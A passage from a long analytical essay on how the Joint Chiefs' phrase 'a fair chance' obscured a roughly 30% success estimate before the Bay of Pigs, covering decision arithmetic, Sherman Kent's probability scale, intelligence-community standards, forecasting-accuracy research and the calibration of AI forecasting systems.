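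If Gleijeses is right, the two sides could have accepted the same number and still disagreed. Suppose that everyone believed the Brigade had a 30% chance of bringing about Castro's fall without US forces. Suppose also that a CIA official thought there was an 80% chance that Kennedy would rescue a failing landing, and that US troops would certainly succeed. That official's estimate of the chance of overthrowing Castro would be:

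0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86, or 86%

Kennedy, who did not intend to send troops, would have put the invasion's chance of success at 30%. An official who expected U.S. troops to rescue the Brigade had little reason to recommend cancelling, however low its chances were without them.

The evidence that the CIA's leaders assumed Kennedy would rescue the Brigade is inconclusive. Gleijeses relied partly on interviews with Bissell and others some thirty years after the invasion, and few documents would record a tacit assumption. The CIA's conduct during the battle fits his argument only in part. On the night of 18 April, its leaders stopped a convoy carrying ammunition to the beach. Its commander wanted a destroyer escort and jet cover, but the CIA leaders apparently thought it hopeless to ask for them. If they had been sure of a rescue, they would presumably have asked. Still, Kennedy had already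 refused a request for air cover on the first morning, so they may have lost confidence by then. Bissell did ask for jets the same night, for a different purpose, and got them for one hour.

A number could have helped to expose the misunderstanding by leading Kennedy to ask what would happen if the invasion failed. A president who hears that a plan will fail seven times in ten is likely to ask that. But the phrase "a fair chance" did not prevent the question, which Kennedy asked on 29 March. Bissell answered that there was no guerrilla retreat, yet the belief in one persisted.

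### How high the odds had to be

Whether 30% is too low depends on what Kennedy stood to gain and lose. Call the benefit of success B, the cost of failure C and the probability of success p. If cancelling costs nothing, a landing is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the smallest ratio of benefit to cost that justifies the landing:

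B / C > (1 − p) / p

If the chance of success is 30%, invading makes sense only if success would be more than 2.33 times as good as failure would be bad (0.70 / 0.30). At 60%, the ratio need only exceed 0.67 (0.40 / 0.60). A president who put the ratio at 1 should therefore cancel at 30% and invade at 60%, so his decision would depend on whether he read "fair" as Gray did or as an optimist would. A president who thought Castro's fall would be three times as good as a defeat would be bad should invade at either figure.

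In reality, cancelling was costly because of the disposal problem (what to do with an unused Brigade), and Kirkpatrick thought that the embarrassment would have been public because so many people already knew about the preparations. If K is the cost of cancelling, the landing only has to turn out better than a loss of K:

p × B − (1 − p) × C > −K

Dividing by C and rearranging gives:

B / C > (1 − p − K / C) / p

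The table gives the required ratio for three values of K. The figures are illustrative, since nobody in 1961 put values on these outcomes.

| Cost of cancelling | Required benefit-to-cost ratio at 30% | Required benefit-to-cost ratio at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| A quarter of the cost of failure | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Half the cost of failure | 0.67 | Any benefit is enough |

If cancelling is half as bad as failure, a landing with a 30% chance of success is justified when the ratio of the value of success to the harm of failure is above 0.67. That is the same threshold as for a 60% chance when cancelling does no harm. A president who gave success and failure equal weight would therefore land at either probability. The harm from cancelling also narrows the range of ratios for which the odds affect the decision. If cancelling does no harm, a president should decide differently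 at 30% and 60% when his ratio is between 0.67 and 2.33. If it is half as bad as failure, he should do so only when his ratio is below 0.67.

Kennedy's view of the cost of failure may have mattered even more than the odds. Taylor's group found that senior officials thought a sudden or disastrous defeat "most improbable", because they believed that the Brigade could turn to guerrilla warfare. Suppose that success was worth 100, cancelling cost 25 and the chance of success was 30%. If failure cost 100, the landing had an expected value of:

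0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × 100 = −40

That is worse than the loss of 25 from cancelling. But if Kennedy believed that failure would cost only 50, because the men would escape to the mountains, the value was:

0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × 50 = −5

If Kennedy believed the men could avoid capture, he should have gone ahead even knowing Gray's estimate. So telling him plainly that they would be captured could have changed his decision, even if plain odds alone would not have.

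The benefit of success was uncertain too. Kirkpatrick described the CIA's intended outcome as a brigade on a beachhead, cut off from the rest of Cuba by swamps and Castro's forces. The agency had arms ready for 30,000 Cubans, who were supposed to get through Castro's army unarmed and wade through the swamps to join the brigade. Kirkpatrick knew of no other plan for exploiting a success. The brigade was more likely to hold a beachhead than to overthrow Castro, but holding a beachhead was worth much less. An estimate of the chance of success was therefore of little use in this calculation if it was unclear which outcome counted as success.

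The arithmetic treats failure as a single outcome and assumes that lives, prestige and Castro's removal can be measured on one scale. It also allows only two choices, but Kennedy spent February and March looking for others. Low odds might have led him to delay the invasion or send the exiles in small groups rather than cancel.

### Plain warnings that changed little

Some people in the government had already given plain warnings. On 4 January Hawkins wrote that if Castro's aircraft and warships could still oppose the landing, "we will be courting disaster". According to Kirkpatrick, Hawkins strongly recommended abandoning the operation if the government would not allow adequate air support. This was clearer than any probability because it gave officials a condition for stopping. But Gleijeses notes that Bissell told Taylor's group the paper did not go much further than his office. The operation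 continued after Kennedy cancelled the dawn strike.

Stating the odds as a number did not change the decision either. Taylor's group confirmed the inspection team's odds of about 85 to 15 against surprise. The team's air evaluation added that the attack would fail without surprise, because a single aircraft with machine guns could sink all or most of the invasion force. The landing therefore had at most about a 15% chance of success. The Chiefs approved the team's report on 10 March and told McNamara that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

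This is the closest test of whether plain odds would have helped, and it is evidence against Gray's view. The Chiefs had a specific figure and an explanation of what it implied, but they still reached an encouraging conclusion. Their stated reason was that the invaders would keep the initiative until Castro located the landing, so they may have rejected the inspectors' view that surprise was essential. The test is also incomplete because no record shows that Kennedy heard the figure.

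Officials' failure to speak up caused as much trouble as vague language. Bissell and Cabell told Rusk of the risk to the ships but refused to telephone Kennedy about the dawn strike, so Rusk concluded that they did not think the strike vital. Taylor's group found that the operation's leaders did not always present their case "with sufficient force and clarity". The Chiefs had a further reason for holding back. They told Taylor's group that they regarded the operation as the CIA's and thought their main job was to provide the support it asked for.

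The group's description of how senior officials saw the plan on 16 April, the day Kennedy formally approved it, is the most damaging evidence against Gray's case. They recognised that it was "marginal and risky" but approved it because they thought it was the last chance for Cubans to overthrow Castro, and because of the disposal problem and the supposed guerrilla retreat. A draft record of the group's lunch with Kennedy on 16 May likewise mentions his many doubts and the pressure to use the Brigade quickly or disband it. If this is accurate, the officials had already accepted poor odds and would have learned little from a figure of 30%.

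That description deserves somewhat less weight because the group wrote it after the defeat, when nobody wanted to admit to having been confident, and because two of its four members had helped to run or review the operation. "Marginal" is also as vague as "fair".

Writing "three in ten" instead of "a fair chance" would probably not have stopped the landing. The figure would have reached Kennedy through Bissell and applied to a plan that Kennedy rejected five weeks later. It would not have changed the problems of disbanding the Brigade or the belief that the men could escape. It might well have lengthened the argument in February and made Bissell's case harder to win. A new estimate for Zapata in April would have had a better chance of changing Kennedy's mind if the Chiefs had given it to him in person, excluded US forces from the calculation and told him that failure would probably mean losing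 the whole Brigade.

### What the record cannot settle

A note from before the invasion recording Kennedy's own estimate of the odds would help a great deal. If he put the chance of success at about 30% in April, Gray's number would not have surprised him, but if he put it at 60% or 70%, the wording of the Chiefs' advice matters much more. Proof that he heard the 85-to-15 odds and went ahead anyway would be strong evidence against the idea that he needed a number. A CIA paper planning for US troops to rescue the Brigade would support Gleijeses more firmly than interviews can.

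Such documents may never have existed. The Cuba Study Group found that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings, "with no arrangement for recording conclusions and decisions reached". They usually handed out papers at the start of a meeting and collected them at the end. Rusk later wrote that historians have had trouble reconstructing the operation because "very little was put on paper". Bissell, Bundy and two of the CIA officers who ran the operation told Gleijeses the same.

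The surviving papers show what officials wrote to one another much better than what they said in meetings. They cannot show whether Gray told the Chiefs his odds aloud on 3 February, what tone Bissell used when he told Kennedy that the chance was "fair", or how bad Kennedy privately thought it would be to send the Brigade home.

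## What later research found about words and numbers

CIA analysts learned how badly vague odds could mislead ten years before the Joint Chiefs wrote "a fair chance". Sherman Kent of the agency's Board of National Estimates described the experience in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964). The essay came out three years after the Bay of Pigs, but his scale of words and percentages grew out of a 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, not the invasion.

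### Kent's scale

In March 1951 the Board called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had thought the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that their odds ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on an estimate, and Gray and Wheeler may have done the same in February 1961.

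With Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, Kent first matched eleven phrases to odds. They gave this up because their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. Their second attempt had five steps:

| Kent's term | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
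| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

They also ruled that "possible" should never take a modifier such as "serious" or "distinct". Analysts were to use it only for something neither certain nor impossible, whose odds nobody could estimate. The evaluation of 3 February might have called the uprising "possible", since it had listed popular support as unknown.

On this scale, Gray's three in ten is "probably not". But Kent wrote in a note that a 30% chance of something important is "highly significant", and that calling it improbable would probably sound more negative than the writer intended. His solution was to use a few more words. An officer who thought the landing had a 30% chance of success and might be worth the risk would have had the same problem. "A fair chance" avoids sounding dismissive, but it doesn't convey that the landing was more likely to fail than succeed.

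The scale was public by 1961. Washington Platt, a retired general, had printed it inside the cover of a book on intelligence in 1957, and CIA officers sometimes showed it on a slide to audiences at the war colleges. Gray or Wheeler could have seen it, but there is no evidence that either did. Kent had no chance to apply it to the landing because his board did not know about the invasion.

Kent's colleagues never adopted the scale as a rule. Some pinned it to their office walls, while others laughed at or ignored it. Foster soon left. The most serious opposition came from those Kent called the "poets", who thought that a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general impression and wanted to keep phrases such as "may well". Kent admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the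 word.

A fixed vocabulary was also hard to enforce. The Director of Central Intelligence, Allen Dulles, chaired the final review of each estimate, and Kent wondered who would tell Dulles that he could not use a phrase he had just written. New synonyms kept appearing, and other specialists already used the same words differently. Photo interpreters, for example, called a site's function "possible" when it was more likely than any alternative. Kent gave up on a fixed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues.

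### How people read "fair chance"

Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, uses the Bay of Pigs story in its training. At one online workshop, the trainer described Kennedy's question and the Chiefs' answer, then asked participants what probability "a fair chance" meant. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice Gray's figure.

The poll shows that the phrase can carry both meanings, but not how officials understood it in 1961. The participants were financial advisers, political analysts, investors and journalists from North America, the European Union and the Middle East who had signed up for a course in numerical forecasting. The company does not report how many of them answered. They judged two words out of context, whereas McNamara had seventeen paragraphs of reservations in front of him. Some probably also knew how the invasion ended, which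 may have lowered their estimates.

People interpret even common probability words very differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The phrase "fair chance" also remains in use. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give it as an example of how forecasters commonly express certainty.

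### The official table

US intelligence agencies now have a table much like Kent's. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them, included it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the 2015 version of the standards for analysis:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Remote, or almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
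| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

"Fair chance" does not appear in the table. A drafter using it would have had to write "unlikely" for 30% and "likely" for 60%. If Gray and Wheeler understood "fair" differently, choosing between those two words would probably have exposed the disagreement before the paper left the Joint Staff.

A table that assigns number ranges to probability words helps readers only if they know it and follow it. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) compared official tables with new ones based on evidence of how people interpret the words. People understood the new tables better than those of the US National Intelligence Council, the UK's Defence Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers seem to keep their own sense of a word even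 when an organisation assigns it a range.

Mosteller and Youtz's averages suggest where Directive 203 may go wrong. As Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) report in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, which the directive would call "very unlikely". They take "almost certain" to mean about 86%, well below the directive's 95%. So a reader who had never seen the table might think an "unlikely" landing had half the chance Gray gave it, a misreading in the opposite direction from the one he regretted.

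The agencies have not been consistent either. The National Intelligence Council divided the scale into seven equal parts, so its "remote" went up to 14%, while the directive's stops at 5%. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency had a list of 34 terms and told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) cite the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, which included a table of probability words but used none of them in its key judgements. The key judgements gave levels of confidence instead. In principle, these describe how good the basis for an estimate is, so a person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

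Directive 203 governs intelligence analysis, so it would not have covered the Joint Chiefs' evaluation, which was military advice on an operation. It probably would not have covered Bissell either, since he was running the project. According to Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, US Army manuals from 1997 and 2009 instructed military planners to look for the course of action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to estimate that chance. Those manuals are too old to show what doctrine now requires.

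A planner can follow that instruction and still leave a president unable to decide. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan as offering "the best prospect for success". Rusk had given Kennedy the same kind of advice about the April 1961 landing.

### How much accuracy the words lose

Many analysts distrust numerical probabilities because they seem to imply more knowledge than anyone has. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. This can be tested by rounding a large number of forecasts. If conviction is the only difference, the rounded forecasts should be no less accurate than the originals.

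The test needs a score that rewards honest odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, show why the obvious one, a "batting average" of correct predictions, does not. Suppose that an analyst thinks a ruler has a 60% chance of surviving the year. If she gets a point for a correct prediction, she can expect 0.6 points by flatly predicting survival. If she instead gives odds of 60 to 40, and earns whatever probability she put on the actual outcome, she can expect only:

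0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The Brier score removes an analyst's incentive to hide her doubts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If she believes an event is 60% likely, her expected score is 0.24 if she says so and 0.40 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues applied the Brier score to 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters, all volunteers, gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range that a verbal category would cover, and measured how much worse the scores became. With three levels of confidence, for example,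 every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The table gives the average loss of accuracy. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Directive 203's seven terms | Three confidence levels | Two categories, as with "we assess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
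| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are huge because their original errors were so small that any rounding multiplied them. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding it to 75%, as a scale with only two categories requires, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Even so, coarse language lost the most information when the best forecasters used it.

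For ordinary forecasters, a well-defined set of seven terms lost very little. This matters for the Bay of Pigs, because the Chiefs' wording caused a different kind of loss. If an event has a true probability p and a reader believes it is q, the reader's expected Brier score is:

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose Gray was right and p was 30%. A reader who also believed 30% would have an expected score of 0.21. A reader who read "unlikely" and took it as the middle of the directive's range (32.5%) would score 0.2106, or 0.3% worse. A reader who read "a fair chance" and took it to mean 60%, as the median workshop participant did, would score 0.30, or 43% worse. Nearly all of the harm comes from not knowing what the word means, and an agreed table would remove most of it if readers followed the table.

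The tournament results also count against part of Lowenthal's objection, because distinctions finer than seven categories carried some information and so did not reflect conviction alone. But the results do not show that anyone can tell 30% from 31%. Almost three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories slightly improved accuracy on the typical question, presumably because the forecasters had been overconfident.

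The conditions were also easier than those of 1961. The forecasters never had to choose words themselves, so the researchers could only simulate how much accuracy would have been lost by using words. Forecasts came an average of 76 days before a question closed, about the same as the 73 days between the Chiefs' evaluation and the landing, but "ultimate success" had no closing date. The organisers had to write every question precisely enough for a judge to record the answer later, so they would have had to define "ultimate success" before using it.

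Friedman, Baker and colleagues begin their article with a version of the Bay of Pigs story that goes beyond the evidence. In it, the Joint Chiefs agreed among themselves on about 30% and wrote to the President rather than to McNamara. The results of the rounding study do not depend on the story, but its repetition in respected journals helps explain why so many readers take Gray's recollection as documented fact.

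### Whether numbers make people more cautious

Another worry about false precision is that a percentage might make a guess look scientific and encourage a president to take a risk he would otherwise refuse. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council avoided numbers in an estimate, saying they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran an experiment with 208 students at the US National War College, most of them military officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Each participant read about three invented operations: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme of aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the chances in words or percentages. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a scale of one to seven. Another 199 students, at the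 Air University, read only a version of the hostage rescue.

Numbers did not make people more willing to act, and among the online participants, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. At the Air University, it was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 and 3.14. At the National War College, overall support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with percentages, and a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about half the time. The evidence that percentages make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from the hostage rescue, the only scenario in which they clearly lowered support in both groups of officials. For the drone strike and the aid programme, officials reacted much the same to words and numbers.

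The words and the percentages may also have described different risks. The researchers divided the scale into seven equal parts, so "unlikely" became 35%. In the hostage scenario, one group read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, and the other read that there was a 35% chance it would. Since people usually read "unlikely" as about 16%, many of those who saw the word probably imagined a safer raid. They also saw a diagram with all seven terms in order, which may have reduced the difference but probably did not remove it.

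If this is right, percentages made people cautious partly because they conveyed worse odds than words did. That would still support Gray's complaint that his phrase sounded better than his number, but it would be weaker evidence that just seeing a percentage makes a leader more careful. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the caution came from careful thought about risk or from distrust of numbers, and they add that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right.

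Percentages also let a reader combine the steps of a plan. The hostages had a 65% chance of being at the suspected site, and if they were there, the soldiers had an 80% chance of getting them out alive. The chance of a successful rescue was therefore:

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, or 52%

A reader cannot multiply "likely" by "very likely", and might well conclude that the whole raid was likely to succeed. The Chiefs' evaluation made the same mistake easy by saying that the air strikes, parachute drop and landing each "should be successful". The experiment did not measure whether anyone multiplied the probabilities.

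In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had participants make the estimates themselves, answering 35 questions about foreign policy, mostly matters of fact such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven terms, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap fell to 6% or 8% with other methods of turning the words into numbers for scoring, and the better half of the participants showed no reliable difference. So Gray's number would have been clearer than his phrase, but a less careful officer who had to supply a percentage might have given one that was too confident.

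### How accurate the numbers would be

The largest public collection of probability estimates by security officials suggests that overconfidence is a bigger problem than the choice between words and numbers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. The officials answered surveys between 2015 and 2023, while studying at four military colleges in North America and Europe.

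When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. They did no better with words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Just over two-thirds of the officials whose scores Friedman calculated would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The officials could usually tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence made this knowledge almost useless.

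The respondents also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever they were asked about. Half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%. McNamara wanted to know in 1961 whether the landing would work. If this bias affects military planners too, he could have tested for it by asking a second set of officers for the chance that the landing would fail and checking whether the two answers added up to more than 100%.

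These were quick answers to a survey, and most of the questions were about facts that officials were told not to look up. Staff work may correct some of the bias or even overcorrect it. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. But Stastny and Lehner found that a prediction market, where people bet on events, was more accurate than analysts' reports, and that reading the reports did not, on average, make readers' own forecasts more accurate. The Chiefs' evaluation was a finished staff paper, but its drafters wrote it in a few days and depended on the CIA for all their information about the Brigade.

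Friedman also tested a very short form of training. Before the survey, some officials read about a page explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. That is a real improvement for an average of two minutes' reading, but answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.250. Each official took the survey only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the lesson lasted.

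## Success estimates written by AI systems

On 5 September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can search the news and explain their forecasts in prose. A president could now get a percentage estimate of a landing's chance of success, with reasons, in minutes.

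### Who uses machine forecasts

Most known customers for AI forecasts are in business and finance. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a co-founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, as calling hedge funds "the quickest buyers". Customers of Mantic, a British competitor, use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also gives a large American company forecasts of regulatory changes in its industry.

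Mantic has also worked for the British government. The newspaper does not describe the work, so this is evidence that officials have tried machine forecasting, but not that a minister has received odds on an operation. The article lists government policy, insurance and scientific research as potential applications of these systems.

Military use is hard to judge from outside because staff papers on planned operations are secret. A language model could also affect an estimate without producing it, for instance by summarising the intelligence reports that officers rely on or by playing the enemy in a wargame. Related research includes *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which tests whether models can reason coherently about a crisis while it unfolds, using only the partial information available at each moment. The experiment does not show that any commander relies on such a system.

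### What a model means by "likely"

AI systems usually express uncertainty in words unless someone asks for a number, so the problem with "fair chance" could easily recur. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew mostly on older surveys to compile the percentages people attach to 115 expressions of uncertainty. Their list includes several phrases close to ones officials used about the landing.

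| Phrase | Average meaning | Ratings | Use in 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chance | 72.4% | 858 | Bissell's own estimate in February |
| Reasonable chance | 61.5% | 27 | A witness's faulty memory of the Chiefs' phrase |
| Fair chance | 51.0% | 188 | The Chiefs' evaluation |
| Chances are not great | 34.5% | 27 | Close to Gray's "not too good" |

The ratings of "fair chance" probably come from a survey published in 1967, so its respondents would be closer in time to McNamara than the workshop participants whose median answer was 60%. On average, the survey respondents took the phrase to mean an even chance. If Gray had written that the chances were not great, the average reader's estimate would have been within five percentage points of his three in ten. However, only 27 people rated that phrase, and an average doesn't show how much readers disagree.

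Language models and people often attach different probabilities to the same phrase. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared two models with 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-3.5 differed from the people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4 matched people on "about even" and "almost certain", but its median for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from theirs. Its median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points depending on whether the question was in English or Chinese. Both models are now old, but Kejriwal (2026) writes in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that the problem persists, giving the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a reader assumes about 65%.

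In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what percentage it attached to each of eleven expressions, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. Taken together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their values agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were higher for most of the others. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

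A gap of that size could change a decision. Suppose that a model's report gives the Brigade an 80% chance of holding the beachhead and calls a successful uprising "possible". With the models' average for the word, the chance of overthrowing Castro is:

0.80 × 0.51 = 0.41, or 41%

With the human average, it is:

0.80 × 0.37 = 0.30, or 30%

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a percentage, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what percentage the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 points. Four small models did worse than a program that always answered 50%, which would miss by 25 points. When Gray and Wheeler replaced three in ten with "fair", they chose a word that the average reader in the surveys took to mean 51%, a difference of 21 points. The best models came much closer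 to the original number, but they were interpreting their own words, so their consistency is little help to a person who reads a word differently.

The probability a model assigns to a word can also differ from how often the model is right when it uses that word. Duan and colleagues collected answers in which models expressed doubt in words, and calculated the value for each word that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o on school science questions, the value for "very likely" was 35.5%. The words "because", "can" and "typically" received exactly the same value, which suggests that the researchers had few examples of each, so the figure is shaky. The general result is more reliable. When the researchers used the human averages to interpret the models' words, the words separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but often less well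 than measures from the model's internal calculations.

A leader can avoid most of this trouble by asking for a percentage. The percentage then has to be accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts are

AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting company Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but projected that AI could overtake them by the middle of 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on ForecastBench, its test of questions about future events. A 2015 study had found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

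The tournament win is weaker evidence than it looks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a human forecaster who works with Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The forecaster thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, although he had an interest in claiming more. He adds that they sometimes misapply the rules of probability and are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning.

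One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That is hard to dismiss as luck, but it may not be typical, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and journalists are more likely to write about winners. A trader can also choose which questions to bet on, which a president deciding whether to approve a particular operation cannot do.

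A system can rank high in a tournament or make a trading profit and still be badly calibrated. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a more direct check of calibration in a different field. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked language models to estimate it from the other agents' results. The models' average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, which is very good. The plausible ranges they gave were much worse, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

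That matters for any estimate given as a range, since a reader will assume that the true value lies within it. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had results for 20 or more agents on two of the three sets of tasks, which gave the models many close comparisons. An officer estimating the chances of a secret landing in Cuba would have had perhaps one close comparison.

Tournament questions also differ in subject from the Joint Chiefs' assessment. One question in the Cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Anyone can follow that in the news and check the answer when the tournament closes. The landing's chances depended partly on facts the CIA was hiding, such as the state of the Brigade, and on what Cubans would risk in a situation they had never faced.

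Testing a model on the Bay of Pigs landing would not show how well it estimates the chance of success, because every current model's training data include the defeat. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites evidence that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably make it answer as if it didn't know. Forecasting companies rerun their systems on past questions, using only the information available at the time. This is a fair test when the event happened after the model's training ended, but no model predates the 1961 landing.

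### What readers make of a confident answer

People tend to overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, whether or not the answers were right, according to Petridis and colleagues' summary of the study.

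UC Irvine (2025), in its account of the research, calls the difference between the two levels of confidence the "calibration gap". It describes a second problem, the "discrimination gap", as the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers narrowed both gaps by changing the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty.

It can be hard to tell from a language model's prose how uncertain the model is. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and researchers can use those probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. According to a review cited by Petridis and colleagues, the confidence a model states is less reliable than this internal measure and more often too high. In another study they cite, models stated almost the maximum confidence whether their answers were right or wrong.

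These findings concern answers to questions rather than forecasts of military operations, so they may not fully apply here. If they do, a long machine-written evaluation would impress readers more than a short one that gave the same odds. The Chiefs' paper had seventeen conclusions and two annexes, and Bissell presented it to Kennedy as the product of careful study. A model could write an equally thorough evaluation in minutes, even if it had no better information than the Joint Staff.

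### Which failures of 1961 a machine estimate would repair

Stating a percentage instead of "fair" would have fixed the vagueness of the Joint Chiefs' evaluation but not its several other faults. Using an AI system makes some of those faults easier to avoid and others easier to repeat.

Forecasting systems, like forecasting tournaments, need a precise question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of a system made by FutureSearch. The blogger wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed, but he had to ask instead whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system gave a 7% chance and listed what would have to go right, including developing treatments against more than 200 viruses and getting people who regard a cold as a minor nuisance to use them.

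That would have been a clear improvement on paragraph q. But the person asking still chooses which event to ask about, and according to the post, the blogger could have gone on to ask about a smaller reduction. Bissell told Kennedy on 8 February that success meant surviving, holding ground and attracting support. If he had typed that definition into a forecasting system, he would have got a precise answer to an easier question than whether Castro would fall.

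**The hidden condition.** A leader's staff can ask an AI system for the chance of an uprising, the chance of success with one and the chance of success without one. They can then check whether the answers agree. If the system gives 40%, 70% and 5%, the overall chance should be:

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31, or 31%

If the system gives 50% when users ask directly about the overall chance, they know something is wrong. Few people in 1961 could have questioned the Joint Staff this way, and nobody seems to have tried.

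However, conditional questions are a known weakness of AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts the blogger consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

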